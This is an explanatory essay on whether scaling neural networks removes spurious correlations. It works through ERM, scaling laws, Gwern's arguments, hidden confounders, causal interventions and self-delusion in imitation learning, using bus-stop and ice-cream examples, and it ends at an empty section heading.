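# The scaling hypothesis and the problem of spurious correlations

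## What the scaling hypothesis claims, and what a spurious correlation is

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that ever larger neural networks, trained in a simple way on enough varied data, will develop general capability without new algorithms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training by repeated small corrections. Much of the argument over the hypothesis dates from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier language model of its design, and it could do many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do.

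Critics object to such training because it rewards a network for learning any pattern that predicts its training data. Some of those patterns, called spurious correlations, stop holding once people use the network. The dispute is over whether more training of the same type removes the resulting errors.

### Pretraining and loss

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, a first stage in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a probability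 of one gives zero. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then repeats the process on more text. GPT-3 was trained this way on 300 billion tokens. No human has to mark the answers, because the text already contains them. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes this self-supervised learning as the older supervised feedback loop without the teacher.

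Statisticians know the general recipe as empirical risk minimisation, or ERM: make the model's average error on the collected data as small as possible. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an input (here the text so far), $y_i$ the right answer (the next token), $f_\theta$ the network and ℓ the loss. The formula contains an average over cases that somebody collected and nothing else. A pattern that lowers the average is worth learning, whatever the reason it holds. Developers do check for plain memorisation by measuring the loss on held-out text, which they keep back from training, but held-out text usually comes from the same sources. A cue that misleads in the world outside can be just as dependable in the held-out text as it was in training.

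A model that has learned nothing from its data spreads its probability evenly over all V tokens, so its loss is ln V, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that is about 10.8 nats. The lowest possible loss is above zero, because a human writer could have continued most sentences in several ways. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) therefore splits the expected loss into the entropy of language, which no model can remove, and an excess that a better model could remove. Determining how much of a given loss is excess requires asking humans, because the text alone is not enough.

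### What a scaling law measures

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as the models, the data or the computation grew. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, followed the curve for computation over two further orders of magnitude and saw little departure from it. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), uses this version:

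$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

L is the loss and C is the computation spent on training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would reduce the loss to 1.24. If the loss is measured in nats, 1.73 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely tokens at each step, and 1.24 to choosing among three or four.

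Because the exponent is small, the loss falls steadily but only with large increases in computation. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about a tenth, and halving it takes nearly two million times the computation. The formula also sets no lower limit on the loss, so it must fail at some point. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their own data, but they acknowledged that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero.

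The loss that falls so smoothly is an average over text much like the training text. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on other collections, including books and Wikipedia, and the loss there fell in parallel, with a roughly constant penalty for the change of source. Larger models thus improved on the other text by about as much as their ordinary loss would lead one to expect. This is encouraging for scale, but it does not show that scale brings extra reliability on unfamiliar data. That would require effective robustness, which is accuracy on such data beyond what a model's ordinary test accuracy would predict.

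An average loss can also hide an obvious fault. Gwern compares a model that picks "he" or "she" at random for a woman called Janelle with a model that always picks correctly. Any reader would notice the difference, but it changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Brown and colleagues considered whether loss might be falling only because their models were learning spurious details of the training text, and pointed to consistent gains across a wide range of language tasks as evidence against this. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that lower loss brings no real improvement. But a benchmark score is also an average, and a model can raise it by using rules that fail on uncommon cases.

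### Two hypotheses and a narrower claim

Gwern distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the scaling hypothesis. According to the strong form, once researchers have a network design that they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly, they need only train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. According to the weak form, which Gwern attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, researchers will also need very large networks, but they must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, and each piece will scale once someone invents it.

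Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "weak" and "strong" differently from Gwern. Their weak scaling hypothesis is only that test loss falls as a power law of computation, and their strong one adds that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. They judge the weak hypothesis falsifiable but uninteresting, since nobody would care about the loss if it had no connection with ability. They judge the strong one unfalsifiable because it does not specify the abilities in advance. From here on, "strong" and "weak" have Gwern's meanings.

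The claim at issue between scaling's advocates and these critics is narrower than either hypothesis. It is that scale alone will cure practical misgeneralisation, with no change to the training objective and no data gathered specially to expose the fault. Practical misgeneralisation is wrong behaviour in real use, caused by what a system learned in training. This claim could be false even if the strong hypothesis is true. Networks might become capable of nearly everything people ask of them and still fail wherever a cue that worked throughout training stops working, because behaviour that is optimal "for all the tasks and data" is optimal only for the data they were trained on. Conversely, larger networks might stop relying on misleading cues while general intelligence still required a new invention. The complaint about falsifiability does not apply to the narrower claim, because an experimenter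 can name the cue beforehand, build cases in which it fails, and test whether larger models handle them better.

### Spurious correlations, by way of a bus stop

Suppose a developer trains a network to predict, from a street camera, whether a bus will arrive within five minutes. In the recordings, people gather at the stop shortly before each bus, so a crowd predicts a bus. When it rains, passers-by also gather there for shelter, and the network predicts a bus when none is coming.

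The link between crowds and buses was a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably in use. "Spurious" here does not mean accidental or false, since the link was real in the recordings and might hold for years at a dry commuter stop. Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on where people mean to use the model.

A shortcut is a rule the model has learned that relies on a spurious correlation, in this case "crowd, therefore bus". Finding the correlation in the data does not prove that the model has learned the shortcut. The model might rely entirely on the crowd, give it some weight alongside the timetable board on the wall, or ignore it. To find out, one has to test the model on a crowd with no bus coming, or a bus coming to an empty stop.

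In the introduction to the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues warned that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows with the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of the training data. They were concerned about training a large pretrained model further on a small, specialised data set, and they offered GPT-3's ability to work from a few examples in its prompt as an alternative. Their argument suggests that increasing a model's size alone adds to the risk and that broader training data reduces it.

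The rainy day is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Some shifts change only how often each type of input appears. For example, crowds may become more common while the probability of a bus given a crowd stays the same. A concept shift is harder to handle because it changes P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the input, so the same input calls for a different prediction. Two pictures of a crowd can be identical even though a bus is much more likely where one of them was taken.

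Causal confusion occurs when a model treats something that merely accompanies an outcome as its cause. This may do no harm while the network only forecasts buses, since a crowd at the stop can be an excellent sign that a bus is coming. It starts to matter when a system acts on the confusion. Software meant to make the bus come sooner would invite people to stand at the stop, which would not affect when the bus arrives.

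Systems that act can also fail in two ways. Suppose a phone app learns to guide travellers to the bus in a town where the only crowd in the street is always the one at the stop, and a traveller then uses it in another town on market day. If the app navigates badly among the stalls and sends her in circles, that is capability misgeneralisation. If it takes her by the quickest route to the crowd in front of the fishmonger, that is goal misgeneralisation, because the app is still competent but pursues the wrong aim. Better navigation would fix the first failure but not the second, where it would only get her to the wrong place sooner.

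### Three cases that scale may treat differently

The expected benefit of more training depends on what the recordings contain. If the camera can see an electronic board that correctly shows when a bus is due, the network has a dependable rule to learn.

In the first case, the training data contain counterexamples, where the spurious correlation gives the wrong answer. Suppose a bus follows 99 of every 100 crowds. A network that uses only crowds does best by predicting a bus with 99 per cent probability, which gives an average loss of 0.056 nats over those crowds. A network that uses the board can reduce the loss to zero. For the one crowd in a hundred with no bus, the shortcut's prediction is always wrong, with a loss of 4.6 nats. Researchers track such failures with the worst-group error, the error rate on the subgroup where the model does worst. Here it is 100 per cent, while the average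 error is 1 per cent. ERM therefore favours the board, but only by 0.056 nats on average, and it is an open question whether a given amount of scale is enough to remove that remaining loss.

If the counterexamples are removed, so that a bus follows every crowd, the crowd rule and the board rule give the same answer on every recording. They therefore have the same loss, and ERM does not favor either. The network learns whichever rule is easier for it to reach. Ten times as many recordings from the same dry weekdays would only add more cases where the two rules agree, but recordings from wet Sundays would bring the counterexamples back. The case for very broad training data rests largely on the hope that it contains counterexamples for every spurious cue. Brown and colleagues noted a limit to that hope when they wrote that a model working from an instruction alone avoids spurious correlations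 unless they occur very broadly in the pretraining text.

In the last case, the picture no longer includes the board. The timetable still brings both the people and the bus, but nothing in the recordings shows it. It is now a hidden common cause (statisticians call it an unobserved confounder), an unrecorded factor that influences both the cue and the outcome. Suppose half the recorded crowds come from a town where a bus follows 75 per cent of them, and half from a town where people gather at the shelter for other reasons and a bus follows only 25 per cent. If the pictures do not reveal the town, the answer with the lowest average loss is "50 per cent", which is wrong in both places. The many counterexamples do not help, because no feature of the picture separates the crowds that expect a bus from those that do not. If the shelters in the two towns have different colours, a network could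 use the colour to tell the towns apart and predict the right odds for each. Much of the disagreement depends on how often real training data contain such clues, which is a factual question.

### What "scale" covers in 2026

In 2020 "scale" mostly meant the scale of pretraining, which included both model size and the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the two have to grow together, because returns diminish when either is held fixed. They advised using most new computation for model size. With ten times the computation, the model would be about five times larger, but the data would only about double. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" work refined this advice in 2022. The split between size and data matters a lot for spurious correlations, because a larger network trained on the same recordings gets no new counterexamples, although it may make better use of the ones it has. More data helps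 when it adds new kinds of examples.

Since then developers have put growing effort into post-training, which follows pretraining and uses worked examples, human preferences or rewards. In reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the news site Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now train all major general-purpose models this way to improve their reasoning. Unlike pretraining, which is offline and uses a fixed data set, reinforcement learning is usually online, using data gathered while the system acts, so the data change as the model changes. Training could therefore correct software that summons crowds to the bus stop, because the new data would show that no bus comes. However, rewards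 can also introduce new misleading cues.

The smooth scaling laws of pretraining do not simply extend to reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it unclear whether conclusions from supervised and self-supervised learning apply to reinforcement learning at all. It fits scaling laws for reinforcement learning, tests their predictions at ten to a hundred times the computation, and argues against the existence of such laws for arbitrary environments. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), however, reports that for a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, a model with lower pretraining loss earns higher reward, and that the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rises as the total budget grows. This link between average loss and average reward does not show which rules the model uses to earn the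 reward.

Developers can also scale reasoning time by letting a finished model spend more computation on each question, either writing longer chains of intermediate steps or making several attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) aims to connect this "test-time scaling" to the pretraining scaling laws, but still lists the two as separate threads of research. Extra reasoning time changes no parameters and adds no training data, so it cannot remove a shortcut from the network. It may let the model work around a shortcut if the model has learned something else relevant to the question, such as that people shelter from rain. It may also give a misleading cue more opportunity to affect the answer. Researchers use the term inverse scaling when performance gets worse as models, data or reasoning time grow, and a model can improve as one of these grows but get worse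 as another does.

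## The argument that scale removes spurious correlations

Critics and advocates of scaling agree that networks learn shortcuts, but they disagree about how long the shortcuts last. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argues that networks learn superficial rules first and later stop relying on them if the network is large enough and the data varied enough.

### Why superficial rules should lose

Gwern pictures a large network as countless smaller models, each of which fits the data in its own way. Many of these sub-models overfit, matching quirks of the training examples that will not recur. But they overfit in different ways, so their errors average out, and the network as a whole is biased toward simple solutions that can grow more complex as the data require. He offers this as a suggestion about a heavily debated question.

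A preference for simple solutions does not help at first, because the sub-models that are quickest to learn and easiest to represent are often superficial ones that memorise pieces of the data or rely on surface features. He summarises this as "Neural nets are lazy." If training ends too soon or the data are too uniform, the network can reach a low loss and still lack important parts of the solution.

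His main example is addition. A network could probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would take up, so early in training the lookup table is more efficient. But internet text contains far more sums than a table of that size can hold. The table must either fail on the sums it lacks or keep growing until the general procedure is smaller. After enough examples, the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums correctly is one that actually adds.

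The variety of the data matters as well as its quantity. Gwern points to experiments with Procgen and CoinRun, video games with automatically generated levels. Agents that trained on hundreds of levels learned to solve those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents that trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. Without enough variety, he says, a network that sees thousands of dogs and thousands of cats can learn a separate recogniser for each and never learn what the animals have in common, because its training never requires it to recognise another animal, such as a ferret. Similarly, a network that models only Pluto's orbit doesn't need to learn a general method for orbits. A network learns more general abilities only if they improve its performance, which requires a model large enough to compute them, enough training to find them, and data that include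 the rare cases where easier solutions fail.

The addition example supports the argument better than most spurious correlations would. A table of sums fails on every unfamiliar sum and grows with the data. But the rule that a crowd means a bus is very short and takes up no more space after a billion crowds than after a hundred, so its only weakness is its wrong predictions, which may be rare. Averaging over sub-models does not obviously help either. It removes errors that differ from one sub-model to the next, but if crowds predict buses throughout the recordings, the sub-models will tend to make the same error.

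### The last bits

The second half of Gwern's argument is about what a network still has to learn late in training. He gives rough figures for a network that predicts text one character at a time. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and learning how often each letter and space occurs reduces this to about 5. Learning words, spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together reduces it to below 3. At about 2 bits, the network's sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 bits they sound human for a few sentences at a time. People score about 0.7 bits on the same task.

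By then the network has learned most of the easy patterns. Its remaining errors are of another type, such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or calling a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive. Gwern estimates that errors like the second add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss. He argues that a network needs rules that capture logic, physical causes and people's motives to remove these errors, because no surface pattern predicts such cases correctly. He concludes that the last bits are the "deepest". Since training always favors a lower loss, it should eventually push the network towards such rules. He compares this to human decisions, where one bad choice among millions can put a person in jail, so a small average improvement can matter a great deal if it affects the right choices.

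The argument is persuasive for a model that predicts human writing as well as a person could, since it would have to handle the freezer correctly whenever the text depended on it. It is less persuasive for models that fall short of that, because they can lower their loss in many other ways, for instance by learning more names, dates and quotations. Even a perfect predictor could go on using a misleading cue that holds throughout the text.

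Gwern raises some of these doubts himself. He writes that the thesis "never struck me as convincing" and that it felt like a magic trick. Computer scientists know of algorithms that would solve every problem in principle but need a computer larger than the universe. Learning from text might have been similarly impractical if learning the subtle signals had required more text than exists, or if abstraction had required a different kind of network. Or a network might have kept absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning anything deeper.

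GPT-3 convinced Gwern that these fears were mostly wrong, and two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that the hypothesis "holds up". GPT-3's successes are good evidence that text prediction can produce general ability, but weaker evidence against the last of these fears, because a network can learn deep rules for some things while keeping surface rules for others. Gwern later became less satisfied with the standard approach to scaling. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he began in 2024, he asks why artificial networks are "smart in such stupid ways" and proposes a major change in how developers scale them, though he rates his confidence in the proposal as "unlikely".

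### The argument from compression

Some defenders of scaling reach a similar conclusion by treating learning as compression. The loss on a token, measured in bits, is also the space needed to store it, so better prediction means a shorter file. Shortcuts are shallow patterns that shorten the file only a little. As models improve, fewer sets of rules can match their compression. The shortcuts drop out one by one, while the true causal structure always remains a candidate because it produced the data.

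A network might learn that a bus is coming when a crowd gathers at the stop, when taxis line up across the road, or when the coffee seller opens her hatch. It could store these as separate rules, or it could learn the timetable, which explains all of them and much else in the street. The more the network has to predict, the more it gains from learning the timetable instead of separate rules.

Statisticians have a formal version of this idea, called minimum description length. It selects the rule R that minimises

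$$\text{bits}(R) + \text{bits}(\text{data} \mid R)$$

that is, the length of the rule plus the length of the data once the rule is known. A longer rule is worth having if it saves more bits in the data than it takes to write down. ERM has only the second term, so any preference for short rules has to come from the way networks happen to learn. Gwern's averaging sub-models are one proposal for how that might work.

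The defenders also expect a network's confusions to be unrelated, so that they cancel as the network grows. That is reasonable for unrelated errors, but shortcuts often have a common origin. For example, the crowd, the taxis and the coffee seller at a bus stop all follow the timetable, so on the morning of a surprise strike, all three are misleading signs that a bus is coming.

### What a perfect rule would save

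A calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose some cue occurs once in every 10,000 tokens of text and indicates which of two continuations will follow. It is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The best a model can do with the cue alone is to give the indicated continuation a probability of 99.9 per cent, which has an average cost of

$$-0.999\log_2 0.999 \;-\; 0.001\log_2 0.001 \;\approx\; 0.0114 \text{ bits}$$

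per occurrence. A perfect rule would cost nothing. Because the cue appears only once in 10,000 tokens, switching to the perfect rule would save about 0.0000011 bits per token.

GPT-3's loss of 1.73, if it is in nats, is about 2.5 bits per token, so the reduction in loss is less than one part in two million. By the scaling formula, a developer could lower the loss by the same amount with roughly 0.001 per cent more computation. Nobody could tell from the loss curve whether the model had learned the perfect rule.

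The saving depends heavily on how often the cue fails. The last column of the table gives the number of failures in 300 billion tokens, the amount GPT-3 trained on.

| How often the cue is right | Saving per occurrence (bits) | Saving per token (bits) | Failures in 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 3,000,000 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.0000081 | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.0114 | 0.0000011 | 30,000 |
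| 99.99% | 0.0015 | 0.00000015 | 3,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The more reliable a cue is in training, the less a network gains by learning other features. The harm from relying on the cue does not shrink in the same way. Where the cue usually fails, a model that predicts from it with 99.99 per cent confidence will be wrong just as often as one that does so with 90 per cent confidence.

These numbers can also be read more favourably to the advocate. Over the whole of training, replacing the 99.9 per cent cue with the perfect rule saves about 342,000 bits, or 43 kilobytes. Under minimum description length, the perfect rule is therefore worth learning if its description is less than 43 kilobytes longer than the shortcut's, and many useful distinctions would surely fit within that limit. Each failure of the shortcut is also a strong signal, because it adds about 10 bits to the model's loss,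 four times as much as an average token. These failures account for nearly nine-tenths of the possible saving, although they occur only once in 10 million tokens.

The argument works where the training data contain counterexamples to the spurious cue and the network's input includes information that predicts correctly when the cue fails. The training incentive may be tiny, but it always favors using that information, and greater scale gives the network more chance to learn to use it.

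If the cue never fails in training, learning the timetable does not improve the network's predictions during training. The compression argument may still apply, because a network that has already learned the timetable for other purposes could use it at the bus stop with almost no further learning. By Gwern's own account, however, the network is likely to have learned the superficial rule first.

When a common cause is hidden, no rule predicts perfectly, and the argument applies only as far as the data contain clues to that cause. Text often contains such clues. For example, some web pages name the forum they came from, and a network could learn from these to estimate the source of pages that do not, then adjust its predictions. People also write about causes directly, which may give a network another way to learn them. A network will still learn these clues only if they improve its predictions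 enough.

### When networks learn rare patterns

Even where the incentive exists, it may be too small for training to act on. Recent work on the order in which networks learn things, though, is mostly encouraging for Gwern's picture. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. A typical token's loss stays high for a while, drops sharply over a short stretch, and then levels off. The drops look much alike but happen at very different times, with many early in training and progressively fewer later. Adding the drops together recovered the smooth curve of the overall loss, whether the researchers varied the length of training, the amount of data or the size of the model.

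A smooth scaling curve can therefore consist of many small, sudden improvements, and a network might learn to handle a cue's failures in a late one. A drop in a token's loss shows that the network has learned to predict the token, but not which rule it uses. When a network picks up a shortcut, its loss should fall on the 999 tokens where the cue is right and probably rise on the one where it is wrong. Wang and colleagues allowed for rising losses when they fitted their curves, but they were not studying shortcuts, and their test tokens came from the same sources as the training text.

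Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation of why the size of the network matters for rare patterns. They start from a common form of the scaling law,

$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, L₀ the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Unlimited data would eliminate the last term but leave the middle one. If the law holds that far, a small model will never learn some of what a larger model can, however long it trains.

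To find out what the small model misses, the researchers analysed a simplified network learning 32 tasks at once. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. Features of rare tasks rank last, so only wide networks have room for them. Small networks also forget what they learn about rare tasks. An example of a rare task changes the network's parameters slightly, but updates for common tasks soon overwrite the change, and the network has to start again at the next rare example. A larger network has already fitted the common tasks well, so their updates are weak and the change lasts until the next rare example.

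Huang and colleagues then tested this on OLMo, a family of openly documented language models, at five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two artificial tasks into ordinary pretraining text. One was comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The rarest version of a task appeared about once in every ten training steps. The 99.9 per cent cue would fail more often, about once every two or three steps. Larger models learned rarer tasks and also answered examples kept out of training, so they had done more than memorise answers. On modular addition, however, only the larger models that saw the task relatively often went on to generalise.

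This shows that large networks can learn from very faint signals, which the argument depends on. But the inserted tasks had no competing pattern, whereas a network learning when a cue fails must do so while 999 other examples reinforce the cue. In the theory, a larger network also keeps what a smaller one would keep and adds to it, whereas Gwern expects better sub-models to replace superficial ones. If the theory carries over to shortcuts, a larger network might keep the rule "crowd, therefore bus" and add the exception "unless people have umbrellas", which would correct its errors on rainy days but not on market days.

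Networks can also deal with exceptions by memorising them. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that networks tend to memorise rarer sequences later in training, that larger networks reach rarer ones, and that memorising speeds up as training goes on. The largest network in the study, with 57 million parameters, was eventually able to learn some sequences after seeing them once. Gwern accepts that for rare problems there may be too few examples for a network to do better than memorise the answer. Memorising one failure of a cue does not help with the next, and it lowers the loss very little in a training run that hardly repeats its text, such as GPT-3's. Even so, Huang and colleagues suggest that a network that holds on to examples for longer can gradually combine them into a general rule.

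If a large model still relies on a shortcut, an advocate can always reply that it needs more scale, and the loss curve will not show whether the advocate is right. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) points out that too little data, too limited a network and unfinished training can all produce similar curves.

Changing the data may be more efficient than increasing scale. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text whose tokens the model was about to learn, and the loss on held-out text fell 11 per cent faster. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent in the data may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. In the worked example, a developer who made cases where the cue fails a hundred times more common would increase the incentive to learn the perfect rule about fortyfold. But she would have to know about the cue first, and she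 would no longer be relying on scale alone.

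## The argument that scale leaves them in place

Critics of scaling can accept that larger networks learn rarer patterns and still doubt that scale will fix misgeneralisation in practice. Their main argument is that when the cause of a pattern is missing from the training data, a network of any size will keep giving wrong answers, however much data of the same type it trains on.

The argument starts from the fact that developers train large models by ERM on a fixed data set. Any such data set leaves out some causes of what it records. Where a missing cause is more common in one place than in another, there is a concept shift, and ERM produces a compromise, as with the bus-stop crowds from two towns. People then use the predictor to choose actions, and those actions create situations in which the recorded patterns fail. The critics infer that scaled-up models will be causally confused. They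 think this confusion is likely to prevent the models from reasoning with human concepts, less likely to prevent them from understanding those concepts, and less likely still to prevent them from becoming highly competent.

### Shorts, ice cream and the sun

In the critics' example, people tend to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines. The training data record the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. Write X = 1 for wearing shorts, Y = 1 for buying ice cream and Z = 1 for sunshine, and suppose that

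$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1, Z{=}1) = 0.90, \qquad P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1, Z{=}0) = 0.25$$

A model that cannot see the weather has to predict from the shorts, and the right prediction is an average of the two figures:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) = 0.90\,q + 0.25\,(1-q), \qquad q = P(Z{=}1 \mid X{=}1)$$

The weight q is the share of shorts-wearers who are in the sun. Informal versions of the argument instead use P(Z = 1), the share of the time that the sun shines, which is a mistake because people dress for the weather. Suppose that in some town the sun shines half the time, and that nine people in ten wear shorts when it does and one in ten when it doesn't. Then 90 per cent of the shorts-wearers are in the sun, and the right prediction is 0.835. Using P(Z = 1) as the weight would give 0.575. The argument still holds after this correction and is slightly stronger, since the right prediction now varies with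 local habits of dress as well as with the climate.

In a cloudier town, only 30 per cent of the shorts-wearers are in the sun, and the right prediction is 0.445. If a developer pools equal numbers of shorts-wearers from the two towns and nothing in the data distinguishes the towns, ERM leads the network to predict 0.64, which is wrong for both. Adding a million more people from each town would only bring the prediction closer to 0.64. Including data from the town where people will use the model is not enough either. If one shorts-wearer in a hundred comes from the cloudy town, the network will predict 0.83 there, almost double the correct figure. The developer has to match the mix of sun and cloud in the place where people will use the model, or include each person's town in the network's input.

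*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which proposes a method for training models that hold up across different data sources, makes a more general version of this point. It proves that a predictor whose error stays equal under every possible intervention on its inputs must be using the true mechanism behind the outcome. It adds that ERM would not in general find that mechanism even with data from all those interventions, because its solution depends on how much of the data comes from each. The paper's example uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. A green digit has an 80 per cent chance of belonging to the class 5 to 9 in one training collection and a 90 per cent chance in the other, but only a 10 per cent chance in the test collection. A network trained by ERM was right 87 per cent of the time in training and 17 per cent in the test. Adding a few digits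 from the test collection to the training data would hardly change what the network learned.

It would be unfair to blame ERM for the ice cream prediction, though. Given only the shorts and the pooled data, 0.64 is the best answer that any learner could produce. In the coloured digits, the reliable feature (the shape) is in the picture and ERM underuses it, whereas here the reliable feature is absent. A different training objective helps only if it brings in further information, such as labels for the towns. Risk extrapolation does use such labels. One version of it minimises

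$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss on collection e and β sets the penalty for doing better on some collections than on others. But its theorems assume that the data include the causes of the outcome. If a developer used it to force equal losses on shorts-wearers from both towns, the only solution would be to predict 50 per cent for all of them, which has a higher average loss than 0.64 (0.693 nats against 0.653). On the coloured digits the method reached about 69 per cent in the reversed test. On a stricter set of benchmarks, which included another version of the digits task, it did no better than ERM overall. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, describe this as the general experience of the field, where no proposal has convincingly beaten plain ERM.

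### Seeing shorts and handing them out

So far the model has only made forecasts. Now suppose an ice cream seller uses it to decide how to raise sales, and shorts have no effect on anyone's appetite. In the sunnier town, 83.5 per cent of people in shorts buy ice cream, compared with 31.5 per cent of the others. A system that treats this gap as an effect of wearing shorts will recommend giving them away.

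Statisticians write do(X = 1) for an intervention that sets X to 1 regardless of what would normally determine it. If the seller hands shorts to everyone, wearing them no longer indicates sunshine, so the weights have to be the plain frequencies of sun and cloud:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(X{=}1)) = 0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.575$$

The figure of 57.5 per cent was wrong as a prediction, but it correctly describes what would happen if someone made people wear shorts. Taking everyone's shorts away would give the same figure, so the true effect of wearing shorts is zero.

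This cannot be determined from the recordings alone, because exactly the same data could come from a town where the weather is irrelevant and wearing shorts itself makes people want ice cream.

| Share who buy ice cream | Sun causes both | Shorts cause the purchases |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose shorts | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| People who chose other clothes | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Everyone, if all are given shorts | 57.5% | 83.5% |
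| Everyone, if nobody may wear shorts | 57.5% | 31.5% |

A camera records only the first two rows, where the columns agree, but the seller needs the last two. Neither more recordings nor a lower loss can show which column is true, because both accounts predict the recordings equally well. The causal hierarchy theorem generalises this point. According to the summary in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), even perfect knowledge of which things occur together is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

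This matters even for a system that takes no physical action, because a forecast can also be an intervention. A bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest makes default more likely. The critics grant that a correct causal model of shorts might forecast ice cream sales rather badly, but they argue that the seller could still learn from it not to bother with the shorts. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* makes a similar concession about its own method, which aims at reliable prediction. Relationships that are not causal can sometimes be useful for prediction, but choosing interventions requires a causal model.

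### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A hidden cause can also mislead a system that imitates people. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told the location, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

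The model predicts the expert perfectly. But if it takes the expert's place, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. It learned P(prize | box) = 1 in training because the expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was. The model's own choice is not, so the correct probability is P(prize | do(box)) = ½. Ortega and colleagues call such mistakes self-delusions. They distinguish them from the ordinary confounding in the shorts example, but in both cases something missing from the record determined what the recorded people did.

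The error compounds over longer interactions. The researchers simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The recorded expert plays the best machine on 60 per cent of turns and each of the others on 10 per cent. If an imitator mistakes its own choices for the expert's, each play of machine 3 multiplies by six its odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best. A failure to pay out should cut those odds to a third, so they still double overall, and the imitator grows more confident in machine 3 even when it loses. In one of the three runs shown in the paper, it played machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. When the imitator treated its own choices as interventions, it moved towards machine 1 in all three runs.

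Language models learn from text by people who mostly knew what they were writing about, so if a person has written that cheeseburgers are on the menu, they probably are. The same sentence is no evidence about the menu when the model has just produced it, but training a model only to continue human text doesn't teach it to discount its own output. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers even though the customer repeatedly corrects it to tacos. They add that if developers put model-written text back into the training data, further training will only confirm the delusions.

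Ortega and colleagues give the most exact form of the critics' claim about scale, that the bias persists "no matter how expressive the agent model is and how much data is available". Even a data set with every possible sequence of actions and results would not remove it, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped all of them. They propose letting the model act during training while an expert, who can see the hidden information, shows what he would have done at each step. They did not know how to do this from recordings alone. They add that the difference between P(prize | box) and P(prize | do(box)) becomes negligible where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and they expect this to be true of many practical tasks.

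### Inferring the place, and inferring the sun

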